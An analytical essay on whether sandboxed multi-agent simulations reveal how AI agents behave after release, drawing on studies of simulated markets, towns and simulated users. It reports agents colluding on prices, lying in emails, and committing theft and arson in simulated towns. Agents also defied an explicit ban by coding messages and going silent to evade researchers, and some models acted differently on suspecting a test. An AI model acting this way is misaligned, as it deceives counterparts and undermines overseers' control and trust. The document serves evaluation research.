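# Whether sandboxed multi-agent simulations can reveal how advanced AI behaves once released into the real world

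## What a multi-agent sandbox test is and why its results are disputed

A multi-agent sandbox test examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour before its developer releases it. The tester places the system in a sandbox, lets it interact with other parties for a while, and records what it does. The sandbox is a closed, artificial setting whose contents the tester controls and whose effects should stay inside it. The system is usually an agent, which is a language model that has tools, memory and a goal, and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. Every other party the agent deals with is a counterpart, whether a person, an organisation or another AI. In a sandbox, other language models often play these parts. A simulated user, for instance, is a language model instructed to act as a customer.

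Developers want to use such tests to learn how an agent will treat real customers, suppliers and rivals. Critics reply that the simulated versions are too simple or too unlike the real ones. They think a capable AI needs an open-world trial, in which it deals with real people, organisations or systems that the tester does not control.

The word "sandbox" comes from computer security, where it means an arrangement that restricts what an untrusted program can reach. AI researchers use it more loosely. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, tried to pin it down by describing a sandbox as eight parts:

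$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)$$

Here $U$ is the system under test, $E$ is the model of its environment, and $B$ is the boundary around them. $C$ is the set of inputs the experimenter can vary, $M$ is the monitoring, $I$ is the means of intervening, and $A$ is the evidence the test leaves behind. $R$ is the residual risk, which includes whatever the set-up failed to represent. Most of the dispute is about $R$. A tester who treats a clean result as a guarantee about deployment is in effect assuming that $R$ is zero, and Singh and colleagues list this kind of over-claiming as a recurring failure of the method.

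### One test from start to finish

Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, maintains a test called Vending-Bench Arena. In each run, usually four agents operate vending machines at the same location and sell to the same simulated customers for one simulated year. Each agent is scored on its own profit. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and drops out if it misses the fee ten days in a row.

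An agent in this market sets its prices, orders stock from suppliers, checks its bank balance and inventory, sees what its rivals charge and hold, and can send them money or goods. It can also send emails, which reach only the named recipient. Its instructions are to run a profitable business, and they include nothing about honesty or collusion. The rivals are only partly realistic as counterparts. They are language models of the kind that companies deploy, and each is also being tested, but none has a real owner and nobody can lose real money.

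The simulator logs what happens, and the researchers also get a summary of each model's reasoning. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20 such runs, with 13 models and 2,583 emails between agents. A language model acting as judge first sorted each email into one of 12 types without seeing which models had sent and received it. Ordinary code then checked factual claims in the emails against the log, and a second judge searched the reasoning summaries for signs of intent. One email classified as explicit collusion came from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 under the name Charlie Downs, which proposed common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water to a rival running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

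Overall, the study classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned (95% interval: 8.9% to 16.6%), meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Each of the 20 runs had at least one such email. Judges from two other model families put the rate at 11.5% and 10.4%, so the finding does not depend on a single judge.

Intent is much harder to establish. About 65% of the flagged emails contained false statements of fact, and of the 218 flagged emails with reasoning available, only 33 had reasoning that confirmed a misaligned intent. That count is a lower bound because the reasoning summaries can leave things out. Much of the rest may be careless record-keeping, although the agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank ledger.

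### What the figure measures

It is tempting to read 12.6% as a property of the models. It is really a rate under particular conditions. Write $P(b \mid m, e, c)$ for the probability of a behaviour $b$ given a model $m$, its surroundings $e$ (instructions, tools, rules, incentives) and its counterparts $c$. A sandbox test estimates

$$P(b \mid m, e_{\text{sim}}, c_{\text{sim}}).$$

Someone deciding on release needs the average over the surroundings and counterparts that the agent will really meet:

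$$\sum_{e,c} w(e,c)\, P(b \mid m, e, c),$$

where $w(e,c)$ is the share of real encounters of each kind. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, so here it depends on how close these two quantities are. Fidelity is narrower: it is how closely a simulated part behaves like the real thing it replaces. More runs shrink the statistical interval around the sandbox estimate and do nothing about its distance from the real-world average. *When Guardrails Look Effective* locates the root of the trouble, for economic simulations at least, in the fact that the 2026 paper describes: the environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers later attribute to the agent.

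Pricing experiments show that changing only the competitor can substantially change the outcome. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a seller running on the open model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices against one competitor. The seller used the same model throughout and was always instructed to maximise profit over a long horizon. Prices settled about 22% above the competitive level against another seller with the same instructions, and about 10% above it against a short-sighted competitor. Against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error, they were 8% above it, or 2% once the algorithm had stopped adapting.

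Both sellers set the market's prices, so part of the drop may just reflect the competitor's lower prices. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it reports how often the tested side itself cooperates. Aggressive strategies from Claude 4.6 cooperated about 0% of the time against other aggressive strategies and about 29% of the time against cooperative ones.

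A more varied set of counterparts doesn't always lead to better conduct either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different providers in a four-seller market and found that markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets would suggest. So a tester who knows that the counterparts are artificial may still not know whether they make a model's conduct look better or worse than it would be after release.

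### What an AI can do and what it tends to do

An AI's capability is what it can do, while its propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives the example of deception, since an agent may well be able to deceive but have little tendency to.

Sandbox tests give stronger evidence of what an AI can do than of how it will behave after release. If an agent finds suppliers, haggles with them and turns a profit in a simulated market, that one success proves it can do those things, at least at the sandbox's level of difficulty. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats such results as lower bounds, because an AI may achieve more in the real world than the test tasks allowed. But if an agent could have lied and instead sent honest emails for a whole simulated year, that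 shows only that it was honest with those rivals and those stakes. It might behave differently with others.

Sandbox tests can also miss rare behaviour. Something that happens in one run out of 1,000 has about a 98% chance of never appearing in 20 runs, even if the simulation is perfect. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn against treating a failure's absence from testing as evidence that it won't happen, and recommend deliberate stress tests over simply repeating normal conditions. They also suggest estimating the failure rate in deployment by multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor, which is larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. This is sensible for failures the tester has seen, but it doesn't help with unseen ones, because their measured rate is zero and stays zero when multiplied by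 any factor.

Bad behaviour in a sandbox is not clean evidence of how a model tends to behave, because the model may believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) described how Anthropic's model Fable considered withholding a refund for a defective item, reasoning that the customer was simulated and nobody would get hurt. It might have refunded a real customer. A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. Kovarik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations stay informative about deployment only if their designers allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

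### Why people simulate anyway

The most obvious reason to test agents in a sandbox is safety. When agents form a price cartel in Vending-Bench Arena, they don't overcharge any real customers. Another reason, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out, is that real human interaction is expensive and slow at the scale an evaluation needs.

Agents are partly random, so two simulated years with the same starting point can turn out quite differently. Testers therefore need many runs to estimate how often a behavior occurs. The runs also need to be long, because an agent's next decision depends on the messages and events that came before it, and a tester cannot explore all those histories with single prompts. For this reason, Reid and colleagues call simulation the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems.

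A sandbox also lets researchers change one factor at a time. Keppo and colleagues could change only the competitor's patience, which is rarely possible with data from real markets. By contrast, Andon Labs has handed a café in Stockholm over to an AI manager. When the company replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT, the burst of publicity around the opening had already passed, so no one can tell from the takings before and after which model was the better manager.

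These advantages are hard to combine with realism. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, asks for environments that are large, faithful to the behaviour of the best current agents, externally valid, safe and reproducible. Its standard for external validity is quite demanding, since it requires a principled account of the deployment conditions under which people should and should not trust conclusions from the simulation.

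### The critics' argument

Several authors with differing aims have each made part of the case against relying on sandboxes. The combined argument has five premises.

1. An AI's conduct depends on whom it deals with. Li and colleagues found that a recent misaligned email from a counterparty raised the odds of a misaligned reply 1.65 times (an association, they stress, and not proof of cause). Working in a group may matter as well: *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against safety guidelines, and the teams did worse on alignment.

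2. Simulated counterparts differ from real ones in ways that matter. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that language models playing customers were more cooperative than people and pushed back less when an interaction went wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of model for the simulated user could by itself move an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

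3. Better simulation cannot remove the difference. Petersson considers it practically impossible to mimic real customers completely. Reid and colleagues add a less obvious difficulty: as a simulation becomes more realistic in general, it can become harder to calibrate to any particular real setting. Plenty of people who are unhappy with today's sandboxes would still reject this premise. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, want richer simulations in which agents and surroundings change together, and some developers replay recorded real conversations with a new model, a method called deployment simulation.

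4. Real-world trials reveal what simulations miss. Real people make requests that no tester thought to script. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* quotes Petersson as saying that "models behave very differently in real life compared to in simulation", and a research programme under the name of open-world evaluations now pursues trials of this kind.

5. Testers can run such trials at acceptable risk. Petersson's talk spends little time on this, but the argument needs it. If lies and cartels turn up in a simulation without any prompting, they could also turn up in a trial with real people on the receiving end.

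The strong conclusion is that no simulation, however good, can show how an advanced AI behaves after release, and that developers have to find out in the real world. This conclusion needs the third premise, because without it the natural response to a poor simulation would be to build a better one.

The weak conclusion is that simulation alone is not enough. This can hold even if better simulations would eventually match reality, as long as present ones leave a gap that real trials help to fill. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) takes roughly this position, treating controlled and live evaluations as complementary evidence. Despite his doubts about simulation, Petersson also comes close to this view. He proposes starting from the operating history of a real business and letting the agent carry on from there in a simulated copy.

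## Whether weaker or uniform AI agents are adequate test partners

The critics' first premise is that an AI's conduct depends on whom it deals with. If that is true, testers have to choose the other AI agents in a sandbox carefully. Those agents may be less capable than the AI under test, they may all be copies of one model, or they may have no history and nothing to lose. Each of these faults distorts the results in a different way.

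A sandbox can reproduce AI counterparts more faithfully than human ones. A tester who knows which models an agent will meet after release can often buy access to those same models, such as Gemini, whereas a simulated customer is only a language model imitating a person. The sandboxed models will still lack their owners' instructions, their accumulated memories and the money at stake. The second premise, that simulated counterparts differ from real ones, therefore still partly applies to AI partners, though less than to human ones.

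### Partners that are less capable than the tested AI

Take an invented case in which an agent can cheat its partner in a deal. Cheating gains the agent 10 if the partner misses it and loses 40 if the partner catches it. If the partner catches a cheat with probability $p$, the expected gain is

$$10(1-p) - 40p = 10 - 50p,$$

so cheating pays only when $p$ is below 20%. Against a weak partner who catches 5% of cheats, each attempt is worth 7.5 on average. Against a strong one who catches 50%, it costs 15. An agent that follows the payoffs will cheat the weak partner every time and the strong one never, and a tester who used only weak partners would expect far too much cheating in a world of strong ones.

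Weak partners can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the agent can propose a price-fixing scheme that costs 10 to set up and yields 30 if the partner carries it out, which happens with probability $q$. The expected gain is $30q - 10$, so colluding is profitable only if the partner succeeds more than a third of the time. With a weak partner who forgets the agreed price and succeeds one time in five, the agent would expect to lose 4, while with a competent partner who succeeds four times in five, it would expect to gain 14. An agent that colludes only when it expects to profit would therefore behave well in a sandbox with weak partners and collude with competent ones.

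The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the misconduct needs the partner to fail or to perform well. No single correction factor can cover both kinds of misconduct, and one test may well contain both. Pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues are at least consistent with the collusion case, since prices rose most when the seller faced an equally patient and capable rival.

Real models don't calculate this neatly, and some may refuse to cheat at any odds. But the distortion arises as long as models tend to cheat more when cheating is more likely to succeed. Skilled partners can also police each other. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a swarm of agents worked on mathematics problems. Some agents cheated without outside prompting, and others later challenged the cheating, also unprompted. Less capable agents might never have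 found the loophole or noticed anyone using it.

Testing only with the strongest available partners can also mislead, because after release a leading model will often deal with cheaper and older ones. Suppose that 70% of its real counterparts catch 5% of cheats and 30% catch half of them. The average catch rate is 18.5%, just under the threshold for deterring cheating, so an agent that cannot tell its counterparts apart will cheat all of them. An agent that can tell them apart will cheat only the weak 70%. Neither agent would cheat in a sandbox with only strong partners. Testers therefore need results for partners at several levels of skill, and need to know whether the agent can tell them apart.

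Equally capable test partners are hardest to find for the most capable model in existence, because its only equal is a copy of itself. Using copies removes the mismatch in skill, but every agent in the test then has the same tendencies.

### Partners that are all copies of one model

Emergence AI, a New York startup, built a simulated town where uniform and mixed populations of AI agents can be compared. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used one model for all their agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

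The towns were otherwise alike. Each had more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, live weather and news, and a constitution that the agents could amend by vote. Every agent had a persistent memory and a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, and the researchers counted each successful punch, theft or arson as a crime.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Violations as a share of actions, among copies | Same model's share in the mixed town |
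|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 or 237 | | |

The crime totals come from alphai.cz's (2026) reading of the company's graph. For the mixed town, the graph ends at 352, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also lists 28 arsons by Flora, a Gemini agent, in that breakdown and 56 in the narrative. These mismatches don't affect the broad ranking, but they are a reason not to rely on exact counts.

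All the agents in the Grok town died within four days amid theft, violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but its agents starved because they spent their time in meetings and neglected what they needed to stay alive. Agents in the Claude town passed most of the proposals they voted on, with 98% of their 332 votes in favour. The town had no recorded crimes, but some agents falsely told peers they had no credits left when the ledger showed unspent ones. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town.

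In the last two columns of the table, Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in mixed groups as among copies of themselves, while Claude agents committed no violations among copies but a few in mixed groups. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

The Grok comparison is imperfect, however, because the rate among copies is an average across ten roles over four days, while the rate in the mixed town covers only three roles over as many as 15 days. In the all-Grok town, a Grok agent was also the conflict mediator, a role with instructions to manufacture conflict by methods that included physical confrontations. A Gemini agent held that role in the mixed town. Some of the tenfold drop may therefore come from the change of roles rather than from living among better-behaved agents.

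Claude's change involved few violations but is easier to interpret. In a town of ten Claude agents, one called Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, Kade committed three in 4,122 actions. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. At that rate, about a quarter of runs of 1,826 actions would contain no violations, so the difference in Kade's counts is weak evidence by itself, although the other nine agents in the Claude town also committed none. The sequence of events is stronger evidence, because Kade broke the rules only against the agent that had attacked it. The Claude town had no arsonist, so testing there alone would not have shown how Claude responds to one.

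Sharing a model doesn't make agents behave alike, either. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed three.

### How the town's rules shaped the crimes

The designers gave the agents the means to commit every crime in the count, with one tool for punching, one for stealing credits and one for setting buildings on fire. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas, and each tool's description said the act was illegal. But the wording sometimes made the offence tempting. The instructions listed punching among the ways to assert dominance and so refill an agent's "Influence", then added that violence was criminal. The arson tool's description reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which sounds more like guidance for playing a role than a prohibition.

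The survival rules added pressure, since an agent constantly lost energy and died when it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could get more by winning its peers' votes in a regular contest, receiving gifts, or stealing. A company's purchasing agent faces nothing like this. The starvation of the GPT-5-mini town is therefore mostly evidence that the model was bad at this game, and I would not read it as a forecast about office software.

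All five towns had the same tools and rules, so these alone cannot explain why Claude's town stayed peaceful and Grok's did not. Chance might explain some of the difference. The ten agents in a town constantly affect one another, so each town is one observation, not ten. If a set-up collapsed in half of its runs, two runs of it would end differently half the time. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same overall pattern, but they publish only one representative run per town and make no statistical claim about which model is better. They also used cheap model versions instead of the vendors' best to save money.

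The contrast between the Claude and Grok towns is probably real under these rules, but it is much less clear how far it carries over to other rules. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University, quoted in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, sees the platform as a way to stress-test possibilities, not a direct forecast.

### Emergence's second series

The company began a second series on 29 June 2026, with stronger models and eight towns. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), seven towns each ran on one model (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth used a mix of them. An agent that spent 24 hours with no energy was permanently deleted. Most towns ran for 16 days, but Grok's again died out on the fourth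 day.

This time the researchers also staged three attacks, exposing the agents to hostile behaviour that a town of copies may never produce. They sent phishing messages, including one impersonating a fellow resident, then circulated a false memo about a law that would shut down the town, and finally released a tool for searching other agents' private diaries. In all seven towns that lasted long enough to face the phishing, agents recognised the threat and warned others, but some agents still opened the links or saved the malicious code. One agent in the Gemini town used the attackers' code to raise its own bank balance and later burned down the bank. When the diary tool appeared, Gemini agents made 185 searches, 140 of them by a single agent, while no agent in the GPT town read anyone else's notes.

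According to Inc. Russia, the agents in the Claude town studied their economy and decided they needed contact with people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, opened public channels and got replies from four real people. They kept pursuing the goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* adds that they stopped using the word "contact" and began writing their messages in code. When the researchers closed the route, the agents took a collective vow of silence, and messages between them fell by about 81%, although they had orders to keep working.

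Using ten copies of one model may have made this plan easier to sustain, since no agent had different habits, but one run cannot settle that. The mixed town again suggested that an agent's neighbours affect its behaviour. Some agent configurations that committed dozens or hundreds of unwanted acts a day among copies almost stopped when they lived beside other models. But the researchers ran each version of the town only once, and they warn that the results show what can happen, not how often. The amount of computation helps explain why they didn't repeat the runs, since the eight towns took more than 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process.

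Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, told La Nación that the more capable models had dropped the most obvious misconduct and developed subtler kinds. He may be right, but the second series also added attacks and changed the model versions at the same time, so comparing it with the first cannot isolate the effect of capability. Nitta also has a commercial interest, since the company promotes systems that require an agent to prove an action is safe before taking it, and Qubit notes that its business services rest on the same logic as its conclusions. The logs should not be dismissed for this reason, because they are public and outsiders can redo the counts, but it is a reason to closely examine the choices the company made before the logs existed, such as which tools to supply and which acts to call crimes.

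### Partners with no history and nothing to lose

In the cheating example, the loss of 40 might in real business come from an angry owner, a lawsuit or customers who never return. A partner that the tester creates for one deal and then deletes can't impose any of these, however skilled it is. If a cheater who is caught loses only 5, cheating is profitable whenever the partner catches fewer than two cheats in three, so even the strong partner, which catches half of them, no longer deters it.

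Emergence World gives its agents a shared past, which Kade's retaliation depended on, but its designers invented the stakes. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) describes a four-week experiment with real stakes, in which 239 agents acted for 239 residents of a temporary Californian community. The agents negotiated over whether their owners should meet, and one that misjudged its counterpart could waste a real person's evening. They found 9,688 potential matches and recommended 572 meetings, and both owners accepted in 147 cases. Some agents still made up information in their profiles, so having real owners did not guarantee honesty. The experiment had no matching group of agents without owners, so it cannot show how much having real owners changed the agents' behavior.

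Real populations also contain counterparts that a tester might not think to include. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that an apparent agent on Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, could be a genuine agent, a hijacked one, one following a human's script, or a human. By contrast, agents in a sandbox usually have accurate information about who everyone is.

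### Checking a simulated town against a real economy

One way to test whether artificial partners are adequate is to have them do something economists have already measured in people. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built a town of 100 agents on the map of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, ran businesses, set prices and shopped. The software accounted for every rupee, so the researchers could follow money from agent to agent across 91 runs.

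When the tourist arrival rate was 12 times as high, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each of those took in about 3.07 times as much. Wages rose by a statistically insignificant 3%, and owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices. In a textbook tourist economy, some of the extra revenue would have reached workers and pushed up prices.

The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. After 13 simulated days, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. By two separate measures, they spent 3% to 4% of the windfall, compared with 20% to 50% for human households. The human studies often count spending over several months, so the true gap may be smaller, but the agents' spending showed little sign of rising toward human levels.

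These agents therefore fail the check as stand-ins for human shoppers and employers. A seller tested among them could wrongly learn that rivals hardly ever respond to a price change. The model may not be the only cause, because the menus started with fixed prices and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 tool calls per run. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might restore the missing link, but they did not test this.

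They also replaced the model behind all 100 agents, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, which changed every outcome they measured. Median wealth fell by 23%, and 62% more agents moved between wealth brackets. Some of this may reflect poorer tool use, since failed economic actions more than doubled. Either way, when every agent runs on the same model, that model's quirks shape the whole economy. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though six matched pairs of runs could have missed a modest effect. This suggests that giving test partners a memory doesn't guarantee that their history will affect the results.

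The length of a run also mattered. After two simulated weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth was almost the same as at the start (a correlation of 0.964), so a tester who stopped then would have concluded that the town's wealth ranking was fixed. After 26 weeks, in a single run, the correlation had fallen to 0.752.

This kind of check works only where there is a reliable real-world figure to compare against. Economists know roughly how people spend a windfall, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often deployed AI agents lie to each other. If the tested agent will deal mainly with other AI agents after release, human spending is the wrong standard, because those agents might hoard money too.

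### Small models as proxies for frontier agents

Using a frontier model (one of the most capable available) for every partner is expensive, and testers cannot get a rival's unreleased model. They could instead record how a frontier agent responds in many situations, then train small, cheap models as proxies that respond the same way. They could then afford hundreds of runs with a varied population.

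The nearest evidence concerns simulated users, not frontier agents, and suggests that a cheap model can sometimes play a user nearly as faithfully as a more expensive one. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores how faithfully different models play a user, then picks the cheapest one that meets a required score. At a required score of 0.84, Gemma-31B qualifies at about 1.75 cents per simulation, while Gemini-3.5-Flash is slightly more faithful but costs 3.2 times as much.

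An average fidelity score would not be enough for testing misconduct, because a proxy has to be accurate about whatever drives the tested agent's choice. In the cheating example, suppose that a real frontier partner catches 25% of cheats and its proxy catches 15%. Cheating then loses 2.5 per attempt on average against the real partner but gains 2.5 against the proxy, even if the proxy matches the partner's wording and bargaining style almost perfectly.

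A proxy also has to stay accurate over a long exchange. If it departs from the original's behaviour on 1% of turns, independently each time, only about 13% of 200-turn exchanges will contain no departure. Many departures will be harmless, but in a market with memory an early departure can change everything that follows. The tested AI may also try tactics that no earlier agent used, and a proxy trained on records of earlier dealings has no example of how the original would react to them.

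A test partner may also refuse its role. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a persuasion exercise, so every agent tested with it there scored zero, regardless of ability. A well-behaved test partner might similarly refuse to play a fraudster, or hold back while playing one, and make the tested agent look better at resisting fraud than it is.

The most direct way to show that a proxy is adequate would be to test the same agent in the same situation, with the real frontier model as its partner in some runs and the proxy in others, and check that the agent cheats, lies and colludes about equally often with both. Telling a misconduct rate of 5% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence needs roughly 430 runs with each partner. That effort would make sense if testers could reuse the proxy many times, but they would have to repeat at least some of the work whenever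 the original model or the tested agent changed substantially.

Small models will probably be better at copying a frontier agent's habits than its hardest skills, such as spotting a well-hidden fraud or holding a cartel together for months. Testers could use small models as proxies to explore many scenarios, then rerun the worrying cases with real frontier models. This would catch false alarms but miss any misconduct that only a highly capable partner makes worthwhile, because the proxy runs would give testers no reason to look for it.

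## How well language models stand in for people

The critics' second premise is that simulated counterparts differ from real ones in ways that matter. This is easiest to check when the real counterparts are people, because researchers can have people and language models play the same customer in conversations with the same agent, then compare the results.

### How a simulated user works

A language model playing a simulated user usually works from a written brief that gives it a persona, a goal, instructions on how to behave and a rule for when to stop. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, relies on such users to score customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. Seshadri and colleagues reproduce one of its briefs, in which a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no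 suitable keyboard is in stock, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. He is detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go.

The agent never sees this brief. The simulated customer writes a message, the agent looks up orders and replies, and they take turns until the customer sends a stop signal. Software then compares the shop's database with the single correct final state. The agent passes only if the two are identical and its replies contain all the required information. τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of this kind.

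The rule for when a simulated conversation ends can exclude some human behaviour. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), most simulated users had to keep talking until the fourth turn, and all of them stopped after the tenth. Most therefore could not leave in anger after two messages, as a real customer might.

Newer benchmarks have changed the tasks more than the way they simulate customers. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ-bench's successor lets the simulated user operate tools too, as a caller to technical support would. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service, but a language model still plays the customer, and no person takes part in a run.

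### What 451 people did differently

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people recruited online. Together they held three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, all with the same GPT-5.2 agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Differences in how the customers wrote may explain the gap. In one transcript, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person typed only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. Of the messages people sent, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People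 also scolded the agent when it made mistakes, while simulated customers tended to politely suggest something else.

The study's User-Sim Index scores how closely a simulator resembles people, from 0 to 100. It averages six scores. Four concern behaviour: style of communication, how much information the user gives at once, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth checks whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth whether the two rate the agent alike. For each behavioural measure, if $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate, the score is

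$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

Very short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 7 on that measure, where equal rates would score 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating people.

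The score for reactions to errors is only a rough guide because it counts angry or accusing words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

The simulators also generally rated the agent higher than people did. People filled in a survey after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. It overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was done.

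τ-bench's automatic score disagreed with people as well. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that it failed to be successful, and 33% of those that it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer cannot see what the agent wrote in the database, and audits have found faults in τ-bench's own tasks and scoring. But the pass mark would be a poor test of conduct even if it were perfectly accurate, because an agent could mislead a customer along the way and still leave the correct database entry behind.

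### Participants in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether simulated users match some groups of people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, roughly 40 in most groups, and gave each four of 18 retail tasks. The agent always ran on GPT-4o.

In a first test that varied only the model simulating the customer, the agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

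The researchers then sorted the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, and picked three tasks at each level from 0% to 100%. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On moderately hard tasks, where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with them.

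To summarise such gaps, the study uses a calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. For all American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. It was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often (39.4% against 50.6%). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the fit was worst for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians, at 18.9 points each. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

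A tester who compared only average success rates would miss these errors. The simulation was off by nearly 12 points at a typical difficulty level, but the errors happened to cancel out, so the averages were almost the same, at 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 50.0% for the simulated customers.

### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies found that simulated customers were about two to three times as likely as people to use polite phrases, and that on average they overstated how well the agent performed with Americans. In both, changing the simulated customers' instructions did not reliably make them more realistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration brought some of its habits closer to people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated users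 a local name and city, which improved the match with Indian participants but worsened it with Kenyans.

The studies seem to conflict over the hardest tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation made the agent look worse. Part of this may come from how they chose the tasks. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 30% with simulated customers, it has a 17% chance of failing five runs in a row ($0.7^5$). The agent was probably just unlucky on some tasks in the 0% group, and would have done better in a second round with either simulated or real customers. Luck cannot easily explain the shortfall on moderately hard tasks. The average retail task had a success rate of about 68%, so results in a second round should have drifted up from 60% toward that average, not down to 39%. With three tasks per level, though, one odd task could distort the result.

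The two studies also differ on length. Simulators were wordier than people in the first study but used about as many words per turn in the second. Seshadri and colleagues removed personality cues from the briefs and used GPT-4o as the only simulator in this comparison, and either choice could have affected the result.

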